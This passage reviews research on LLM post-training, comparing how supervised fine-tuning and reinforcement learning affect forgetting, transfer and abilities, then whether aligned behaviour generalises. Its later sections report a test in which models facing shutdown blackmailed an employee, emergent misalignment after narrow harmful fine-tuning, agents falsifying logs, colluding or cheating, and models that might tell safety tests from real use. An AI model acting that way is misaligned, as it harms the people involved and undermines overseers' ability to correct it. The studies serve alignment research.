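The researchers tested the idea on a small network that classified images of handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different answers were equally correct. Suppose the starting network, given an image of a 4, assigns 40% probability to "4", 20% to "8" and 40% to odd digits. The nearest fully correct distribution keeps the two-to-one ratio, with "4" at 67% and "8" at 33%. A teacher who labels every even image "0" is equally correct, but imitating that teacher moves the network much further from where it started. The network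 had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured how much of that skill it lost.

The KL divergence between the starting and tuned networks, measured only on the digit images, predicted how much the network forgot with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). The fit was looser for the language models, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated the fully correct distribution nearest to the starting network's and used it for SFT, which caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as the reinforcement learning had. Forgetting therefore depended more on what the model learned than on which algorithm trained it.

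They also tested whether the reduced forgetting came from on-policy training or, as another group had proposed, from learning from mistakes. A model trained on-policy on only its own correct answers kept its old abilities about as well as one trained with GRPO, which also uses incorrect answers. This result does not refute Goldberg's argument for negative feedback, which concerned what a model learns about the new task.

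Forgetting less is only part of generalising better. Lin and colleagues added a penalty to SFT for moving away from the starting model, which improved performance when the instructions changed. But it helped less than varying the prompts, and it sometimes lowered scores on familiar and harder problems. A model kept close to its starting point retains its earlier abilities but may fail to learn reasoning that transfers.

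### Difficult examples and internal features

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, propose that reinforcement learning benefits from ignoring some of its training data. GRPO's comparison of answers to the same question gives each one an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

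If two of eight answers are right, GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. GRPO therefore in effect trains only on questions of medium difficulty, while SFT trains on all of them.

To test this, Lu and colleagues sorted their training images by how often a model named or located the object correctly in eight attempts, and ran SFT on each group separately. After training on the hard photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved by 7 points on similar photographs but fell by 14 on artistic renditions such as drawings. Training on the medium-difficulty group produced a similar gain on photographs and a small gain on the renditions. Mixing in just 5% of hard examples lowered the score on renditions by almost 4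 points.

Removing the hard examples largely solved the problem. Averaged over four out-of-distribution tests, ordinary SFT scored 57.6%, GRPO 59.5% and SFT without hard examples 61.1%. (The paper gives 62.1% for the last figure, but its four scores average 61.1%.) Most of these runs trained only a small set of added weights. When Lu and colleagues trained all the weights of the 3-billion-parameter model on medium examples, SFT scored below GRPO on artistic renditions, at 45% compared with 51%.

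The harm from hard examples resembles what Gekhman and colleagues found with unknown facts. When a model learned answers that the base model could never produce, its other answers got worse. The model can't work out from a label alone why an image it always gets wrong shows one object and not another, so it may memorise incidental details.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on Huan and colleagues' mathematics data, again with SFT and GRPO. They then compared the models using a *sparse crosscoder*, a small network that describes the internal activity of two or more models with one shared list of features. Most features were common to the base and tuned models. SFT added many features that were almost exclusive to the tuned model and removed some of the base model's features, while GRPO did little of either.

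Shi and colleagues looked for features connected with transfer by collecting questions outside mathematics that the base model got wrong and the GRPO model got right. They found 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger that were more active after GRPO training on those questions across five tests. Switching these features off made the smaller GRPO model fail 14% to 46% of the selected questions, depending on the test. Turning them up in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the errors. The same features also affected two tests not used to find them.

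These interventions are weaker evidence than they seem, because Shi and colleagues used only questions that the GRPO model had answered correctly and the base model had answered incorrectly. Any disturbance could therefore only lower the GRPO model's score and raise the base model's. On questions with four options, random guessing would correct 25% of the base model's errors. Some of the gains were well above that and others below it, so the result needs a comparison with randomly chosen features. The training also lasted only one pass through the data, which for SFT is about the stage where Ren and colleagues saw poor transfer. The features may look different after eight passes.

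### Accounting for the conflicting results

Training length is the best explanation for the disagreement over transfer from mathematics. Ren and colleagues got both outcomes from the same base model and data by changing how long they trained. Their final scores can't be compared directly with Huan and colleagues' scores for reinforcement learning, because the two groups measured performance differently. Even without further training, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 29.7% on programming in one study and 37.5% in the other. The direct comparison with GRPO is more useful, but there is only one, and the two methods used different amounts of computation.

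For the card game, differences in training data explain most of the conflict. Lin and colleagues first reproduced the collapse of SFT, then eliminated it by using varied prompts and worked reasoning with the same loss function. The original slogan therefore describes SFT on examples with fixed instructions and no long reasoning. Differences in data may also explain why hard images did harm while hard mathematics problems helped, since a worked solution gives a model intermediate steps to learn and a label does not. Lu and colleagues' results support this explanation. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a teacher's worked reasoning, ordinary SFT averaged 53.9% on reasoning tests and GRPO 53.1%. Training only on the medium-difficulty examples raised the SFT average to 55.3%, so difficulty still made a difference.

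The starting model matters most for the results on forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues used a small instruction-tuned model and measured what it lost, whereas Ren and colleagues used larger base models and mostly measured what they gained. The safety results suggest that both findings are true, since the eight passes that made Qwen3-14B better at science, programming and following instructions also made it less likely to refuse a harmful request.

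## Tests of whether post-training adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

A higher score after training can mean that a model has gained an ability (creation) or that it uses an existing one more reliably (elicitation). Most of the experiments comparing SFT with reinforcement learning scored single attempts, which can't distinguish the two. Other researchers have tried to measure what the base model could already do by giving it a few examples, a better prompt or hundreds of attempts at each problem.

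### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which format to use when it answers people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts and answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the others themselves.

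Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a copy of LLaMA 65B fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 example conversations, the share of excellent replies in longer chats rose from 45% to 76%.

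The comparison between LIMA and the model trained on Alpaca's data is the best controlled, because both had the same base model. DaVinci003 had a different base model, so LIMA's lead over it is weak evidence about the value of RLHF. The test prompts also included many requests for advice or creative writing, where a clear, friendly answer can please a judge without demonstrating much ability.

### Getting an aligned model's answers from its base model

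If alignment only selects among answers a base model can already write, the right prompt should produce similar ones without further training. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested this with 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history is. They gave each base model three example questions with the aligned model's answers, sampled five answers to a new question, and kept the one that shared the most words with the aligned model's answer.

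With the best prompts, the vocabulary overlap between the base and aligned Llama 2 models' answers was 0.33 on general questions and 0.31 on controversial ones, where 1 would mean identical vocabulary. Two answers from the aligned model to the same question overlapped by an average of 0.34 on general questions and 0.36 on controversial ones. By this measure, the base model's answers could be about as similar to the aligned model's answers as the aligned model's answers were to each other.

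But those prompts also contained a summary of the answer the base model was supposed to match, so part of the content came from the aligned model. The comparison is also between the best of five samples and an average. The result is good evidence that the base model could already write in the aligned model's style, but weaker evidence that it would have chosen the same content.

Lake and colleagues also offer a less worrying explanation for the loss of variety that Kirk and colleagues found after RLHF. When asked a controversial yes-or-no question, the Llama 2 base model usually argued for one side, while the chat model more often gave both sides in one longer answer. GPT-4 tended to rate the base model's answers as unhelpful when they contained information that the chat model's answers lacked.

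### Scores that keep rising with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that chat prompts are the wrong place to look for new abilities. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 or so examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that require several facts. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

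P ∝ D^(1/b)

Under this law, each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor. If b were 5, for example, the factor would be about 1.15. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten eventually, but it did not clearly do so in these experiments.

They also fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples each, one on LIMA's data and the other on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA-trained model answered 14.7% of new GSM8K problems correctly, and the GSM8K-trained model 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answer 84% of the time and the GSM8K-trained model's less than 1% of the time. A preference test like Zhou and colleagues' can therefore miss a threefold difference in mathematical accuracy.

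Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the models' errors by type and found that formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 fine-tuning examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. This counts against the claim that a few examples are enough for every task. It doesn't show that fine-tuning created the reasoning, since more examples could also make the base model's existing reasoning more reliable.

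### Measuring adaptation in bytes

Part of this disagreement comes from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a quantity. The *complexity* of a task T at score δ is the length of the shortest program that achieves at least that score:

C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

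A second version, C(T, δ | θ), lets the program use a model's weights θ without counting them towards its length. Without a model, a program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems would have to contain a lot of information about language and arithmetic. With a good model, it might only need to load the model and add a prompt. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that, for many complex tasks, a short program is enough if it can use a pretrained model.

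No general procedure can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and measured their lengths, each of which is an upper limit on the complexity. Some programs contained a prompt, others contained compressed training examples and code to fine-tune the model on them, and the longest contained extra weights to add to the model. The lengths excluded standard software libraries.

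Very short programs greatly improved the models' scores. The three base models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, started with accuracies between 3% and 30% on GSM8K. A 545-byte program raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For English-to-French translation, a 499-byte program raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

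These figures largely support both Zhou and colleagues' view that a base model can become good at a task with little post-training and Raghavendra and colleagues' view that it can need much more to reach its best. The first 545 bytes brought most of the improvement on GSM8K, while a program about 275 times as long added only 6 more points. Even the longest programs scored only slightly higher than that, so reaching the highest possible score may require much more information.

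Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models before and after post-training. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model needed a program of about 0.6 megabytes to reach its best GSM8K score and one of 3 megabytes to reach its best score on instructions with checkable requirements. SmolLM3's base model needed about 6 gigabytes on GSM8K. After post-training, increasing the program's length beyond about a kilobyte made little difference for either model. Post-training shortened the required program by several orders of magnitude. However, the models' developers had included training data for both tests in post-training, which may explain part of the effect.

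Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K, and no program the researchers tried, whatever its length, closed that gap for the base model. A better program might exist, since the measurements are only upper limits. They also count only the finished program and ignore the computation needed to find it, so a base model that needs only 151 kilobytes of adjustment may still need a long training run to find that adjustment.

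### Counting problems solved in many attempts

A more direct test is to let the base model try again. *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. It scores 1% with one attempt per problem (k = 1) but about 92% with 256 attempts (k = 256). A trained model that always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest scores 80% in both cases. The base model overtakes the trained one at about 160 attempts per problem, and only the base model can solve the remaining 20% of problems.

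Researchers usually draw a larger number of answers, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate the chance that a random selection of k answers contains at least one correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, if 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The models tested included Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and several others. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128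 attempts.

In a controlled run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
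| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the loss at k = 256 came after step 150. By then the model was still improving quickly on its training problems but barely on new ones, so some of the narrowing may come from training too long on too few problems. Three of the six reinforcement-learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the new problems. The evidence that RLVR failed to extend the range of solvable problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that it necessarily shrinks that range.

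They also checked which problems each model solved. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128, which resembles Kirk and colleagues' finding that a stronger penalty reduced variety.

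By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger and stronger model, scored well above its base model at every value of k tested. Yue and colleagues concluded that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had introduced patterns that the base model lacked, whereas RLVR trains a model only on its own samples.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found a similar pattern on a small scale.

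The 2026 paper describes 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Longer training did improve reasoning modestly beyond this.

### Replies to the pass@k results

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that pass@k gives base models credit for lucky guesses. They counted a correct answer only if an 8-billion-parameter language model also judged its reasoning correct. By this stricter measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with RLVR scored higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024.

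They also explained how a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning. Let p be the share of samples with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. With many samples per problem, the average GRPO advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

faulty reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, sound reasoning gets an advantage of about 1.5 and faulty reasoning about −0.4. Training therefore favours sound reasoning whenever it succeeds more often than faulty reasoning does.

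This explains why sound reasoning becomes more common, but not how a model could learn a kind of reasoning that never appears in its samples. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain Yue and colleagues' programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests. In mathematics, they read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it could solve, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. The automatic judge is also imperfect, and with 1,024 attempts, one mistaken approval is enough to count a problem as solved.

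Another reply is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged training on varied tasks improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The method periodically replaced the reference model, which loosens the KL constraint. However, higher average scores don't by themselves show that the starting model couldn't have solved the same problems with more attempts. NVIDIA, whose researchers developed ProRL, later described performance plateaus as a remaining problem.

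*Select and Improve* (2026) tested, in a more controlled way, whether a model can learn a missing strategy through reinforcement learning. The researchers first fine-tuned models on arithmetic problems solved by reasoning forwards, backwards or a mixture of the two. Reinforcement learning then helped the single-strategy models extend their method to problems of six to nine steps, up from two to five. But accuracy levelled off at about 60% for the forward-only model and 50% for the backward-only model, because neither improved on problems that required the other strategy. The model that had seen both strategies learned to choose between them.

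### A curriculum with some help from a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get past this limit in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. GRPO can learn from a problem only if the model gets it right at least once, so the hardest problems rarely contribute to training. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts.

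Cai and colleagues trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, they sampled up to 256 answers per training problem to find the problems the model could barely solve or not solve at all. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, then ran GRPO on problems chosen to suit the model's current ability. They tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

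Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had failed 538 test problems in total (counting each model separately), and 226 of these became solvable. About 38 problems that the starting models had solved were no longer solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

The result shows that post-training can extend what a model solves within a fixed number of attempts, but not that reinforcement learning alone did so. The teacher's solutions added outside information, and the main comparison doesn't include a model given those solutions without reinforcement learning. Ordinary RLVR also had very uneven effects, raising Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 by 24 points and lowering Llama 3.1 8B's on MATH500 by 18.

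Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to judge mathematical reasoning, solved only 15% of MATH500 on its first attempt here. Some problems may therefore have been counted as "unsolved" because answers were cut off or badly formatted. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that RLVR mostly sharpens abilities on problems a base model already solves and may add new ones near the edge of its competence. That fits these results better than a general rule that RLVR always adds abilities or never does.

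### The limits of repeated sampling

A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 1.2%. A model with a success rate of 0.3% would fail all 256 attempts almost half the time. If training raised that rate to 3%, the problem would probably move from "unsolved" to "solved", although the model could already solve it occasionally before training.

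A model can also reach a correct answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. Language models don't guess uniformly, and checking the reasoning removes some lucky answers, but the risk of counting one as a success grows with the number of attempts.

For long tasks, comparing a post-trained model with its base model becomes almost meaningless. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes. It completes the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts, so its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is under 1%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the model completes the task on its first attempt 37% of the time. The model could already do each step before training, but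 it had little practical chance of finishing the task. Whether training elicited an ability or created one therefore depends on whether ability is judged by the step or by the whole task.

Many real tasks also don't allow repeated attempts. An agent can't take back the bad emails it sends before a good one, and a user who receives 256 proofs still has to find the correct one. Pass@k requires a reliable checker, which is why nearly all this evidence concerns RLVR. For RLHF, where the quality of an answer is often a matter of judgment, the closest equivalent is Lake and colleagues' attempt to reproduce aligned answers by prompting, which covered only small models and open-ended questions.

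## Tests of whether aligned behaviour itself carries over to new situations

A model can handle an unfamiliar situation skilfully and still not do what its developer intended. In a fictional test that Anthropic published in 2025, a model working as a company's email agent learns that the company plans to shut it down, and can prevent this by blackmailing an employee over an affair. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail. Their ability to read the emails and plan had carried over from chat to office work without their good conduct.

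*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mostly to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training was RLHF on ordinary chats without tool use, which had been enough when people mainly chatted with the models. In the email test, the model seems to have taken the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. In a related test, it misbehaved more often when the researchers gave the AI character a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

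Most of the experiments on transfer to new tasks measured competence on problems such as mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of the model's goals. Testing whether intended behaviour carries over requires situations in which a capable model could behave as intended or not. Training can even improve competence while making behaviour worse, as when Ren and colleagues' training on long reasoning improved science scores but weakened refusals.

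### Whether capabilities or alignment generalise further

The alignment researcher Nate Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that capabilities generalise better than alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the main reason in an essay that year. A model with a false belief makes predictions that fail, and those failures push it towards the truth in any environment. But many different goals fit the same training examples, and nothing comparable corrects a goal that matches the trainers' wishes on those examples but differs from them elsewhere.

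Both writers use human evolution as an illustration. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire, not a wish to spread their genes. People later used their intelligence to invent technology that took them to the moon, but they also invented contraception, which let them satisfy sexual desire without having children.

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the dispute, considers evolution a poor analogy for AI training but keeps the underlying worry. An agent that thinks up new ideas, picks out the good ones and builds on them will keep creating situations that its training never covered. It can still use experiments and logic to learn which ideas work in those situations, but not to learn which outcomes its developers would want.

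Beren Millidge argued the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). The main argument is that judging is usually easier than doing. For example, young children know what they want long before they can get it. People write about their values constantly, so a language model learns a great deal about them in pretraining. A judge can also deal with uncertainty by assuming that anything unfamiliar is bad, but an agent that has to get something done can't avoid uncertainty so easily.

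Millidge also points out that the part of a reward model that produces the score is often a small layer on top of a language model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the layer relies on everything the large network underneath has learned. Kirk and colleagues' results support Millidge's argument better, since their reward model lost little accuracy when moved from Reddit posts to news.

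Millidge's reasons mostly concern whether a model can recognise what people want, while Soares asks whether it will still act accordingly once its circumstances have changed. The blackmail test shows that a model can recognise what people want and still act against it. In one of the transcripts that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the model wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and then argued that the stakes justified it. Millidge accepts that researchers do not fully understand how to instil values in a model, as opposed to teaching it about them. According to the review, optimists and pessimists disagree on much the same point. Optimists assume that the model has a robust motivation to help, or that people will supervise it closely enough to correct it, and pessimists doubt both.

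### Reward models that preferred text like the internet

Even recognition can fail in ways that ordinary tests miss. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on another, for 69 such pairs. Every test item had two responses, and the reward model had to pick the one that followed the instruction better, so guessing would score 50%. To avoid blaming poor transfer for a lack of ability, they also calculated

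elicitation = accuracy after training on the original data / accuracy after training on the test task

A LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters was trained to judge answers to Python programming problems. It then picked the better answer to 84% of questions about US history. Its elicitation score was 87%, meaning it reached most of the accuracy that direct training on history would have given it. On programming problems in an altered version of Python, its elicitation score was 96%.

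Clymer and colleagues then wrote items in which following the instruction conflicted with something that usually goes along with it. In a simplified example, the responder is told to name, without using capitals, an animal that barks, and is also told that using capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the disobedient answer higher. They also gave higher scores to accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and to answers that repeated common misconceptions.

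These mistakes resembled those of a much simpler rule: pick the response to which the untuned language model assigns a higher probability. The reward model agreed with that rule on 70% of test items and with the correct answer on only 66%. It had apparently learned to favour the kind of text or speaker that is common on the internet. Clymer and colleagues could not establish why. If the reward model had learned to use probability as a shortcut, it should have done so most after training on data where the shortcut worked well, but this correlation was weak (0.2).

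Larger models did better when the subject or difficulty changed, but on average they did no better on the items designed to expose a wrong rule. The models are old and their sizes spanned only a tenfold range, so the trend may not extend to current models. The experiment still weakens Millidge's argument, because a reward model that does well on a subject far from its training data may be scoring answers on something other than what its trainers wanted.

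### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a narrow change in training can alter a model's behaviour on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, written in response to prompts that had not asked for flaws. The model then sometimes recommended crimes or praised dictators when asked about things other than programming. They called this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% on a broader set of 48.

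The effect largely disappeared when the prompts presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the model seemed to learn something from the apparent intention behind the code. Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating, and examples of unpopular taste in music.

There are several explanations of why harmful behaviour spreads beyond the task it was trained on. One, described in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), is that general harmfulness is a more stable solution than harmfulness confined to one task, and fits the training data with a lower loss. Nadaf attributes the effect to a representation of character that the model has before the harmful training begins. To find it, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers after two introductions, one describing the speaker as reckless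 and one as careful, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed. Removing that difference throughout a harmful fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Adding the difference to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is strong evidence that the representation can cause misalignment, but weaker evidence that it explains the spread. Removing the representation also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so there was nothing left to spread. The educational framing also did not help in Nadaf's own runs with insecure code. Misaligned answers occurred 4.5% to 8.0% of the time with the framing, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% without it.

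Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how close 822 chatbot prompts were to the harmful training data in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers, and the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models instructed to act evil showed no such pattern. Putting the same training content in a different format, such as medical advice written as code, roughly halved the effect on average.

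The correlation of −0.73 comes from the layer of each network with the strongest correlation, so it somewhat overstates how well the method works, although many other layers showed the same trend. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. A representation of character could still be part of the mechanism, and its influence could depend on how much a new prompt resembles the training data.

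In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, so the overall rate is an incomplete measure. They regard the cause as unresolved, partly because each explanation rests on different models and data.

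Emergent misalignment, whatever its cause, suggests that training on behaviour can have more than local effects, and good behaviour can spread too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's ordinary reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of training without those conversations on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and three tests showed a significant decline.

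In a stricter version, the added conversations were all about health. The model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating on programming tasks. The rewards followed written criteria for each conversation, so this is evidence for reinforcement learning aimed at good behaviour in general, not for human preference comparisons in particular. Across OpenAI's released models, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only about 0.11, so "alignment" is not a single quantity that such training raises.

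### Documents about how AIs behave

Developers can also try to shape a model's behaviour before post-training begins. Web text contains many stories and warnings about AIs that turn on people, and a model that learns to associate AIs with such behaviour might produce it when acting as one. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They varied only the text about AI, either filtering it out or adding synthetic articles, stories and papers that made up about 1% of the data.

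The tests described a situation and offered the model a good and a bad course of action. Tice and colleagues had written synthetic documents about the situations in one set of questions, drawn from articles, but not about those in another set, drawn from textbooks. The base models chose the bad action this often:

| Text about AI in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
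| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents also improved behaviour on questions they did not cover, and the improvement remained after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained model chose the bad action on 9% of article questions, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The aligned documents lowered average capability scores by 2 to 4 points and did not protect models against emergent misalignment. In every main test, models chose between two written options. Tice and colleagues also left out the reinforcement learning on reasoning that current models go through.

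In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI researchers studied midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. They made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. One version trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs, another trained on 230,000 about misaligned AIs, and the third skipped midtraining. Each set of documents contained about 340 million tokens.

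All three versions then went through supervised fine-tuning and RLVR on mathematics, programming and other reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not hide or amplify the effect of the documents. The three models ended up about equally capable.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the aligned documents gave the best results and the misaligned ones the worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions.

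Seven chat tests covered deception in real ChatGPT conversations, compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, blackmail and other behaviour. The models trained on aligned documents scored about the same as those trained on misaligned documents on five of the tests, better on the blackmail test, and worse on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both versions scored at least as well as the model trained on neither set. Reasoning training raised the scores on every chat test except blackmail, even though it contained no safety data.

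The documents had no consistent effect on agent tasks, which tested whether a model would secretly break rules or cheat on programming problems that had no honest solution. The model trained on aligned documents did best on tests of whether it would falsify logs or collude with another AI, but worst on a test that involved checking long documents. The three models' average results across all the agent tests did not differ significantly.

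The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. They agree on multiple-choice questions, the only place where Tice and colleagues demonstrated their main effect. OpenAI's results are evidence against assuming that a model that picks the good option in a multiple-choice question will also behave well as an agent. Such documents might still work, since the researchers tried only one collection, one amount and one point in training.

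Both studies also produced the same odd result. After post-training, the model that Tice and colleagues trained with added documents about misaligned AIs misbehaved less than the one pretrained on ordinary text. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on text about misconduct makes the idea of alignment more prominent in the model, which makes its behaviour easier to shape in later training. Neither study tested this explanation.

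### Changing which behaviour a model expresses

Good behaviour in training can also fail to carry over because the model has learned to treat training as a special case. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* (2026) starts from the idea that a language model can contain a mixture of *policies*, or ways of behaving, each tied to certain conditions. Reinforcement learning may then change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies themselves.

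Suppose a model has learned two policies, one that solves problems marked A and fails those marked B, and another that does the reverse. If a developer trains only on problems marked A, reinforcement learning favours the first policy, and performance on B falls even though the problems are just as easy. Researchers used supervised fine-tuning to build a mixture of policies into a model, then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions carrying one of two formatting tags. Whichever tag they trained on, performance on identical questions with the other tag dropped to zero.

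This deliberately constructed case may not resemble failures that arise naturally. But it shows that a model's scores can rise in training while it fails completely elsewhere, and that a model can fail at a task without having lost the ability to do it. The same could happen with aligned behaviour if a model learned to tell a safety test from real use.

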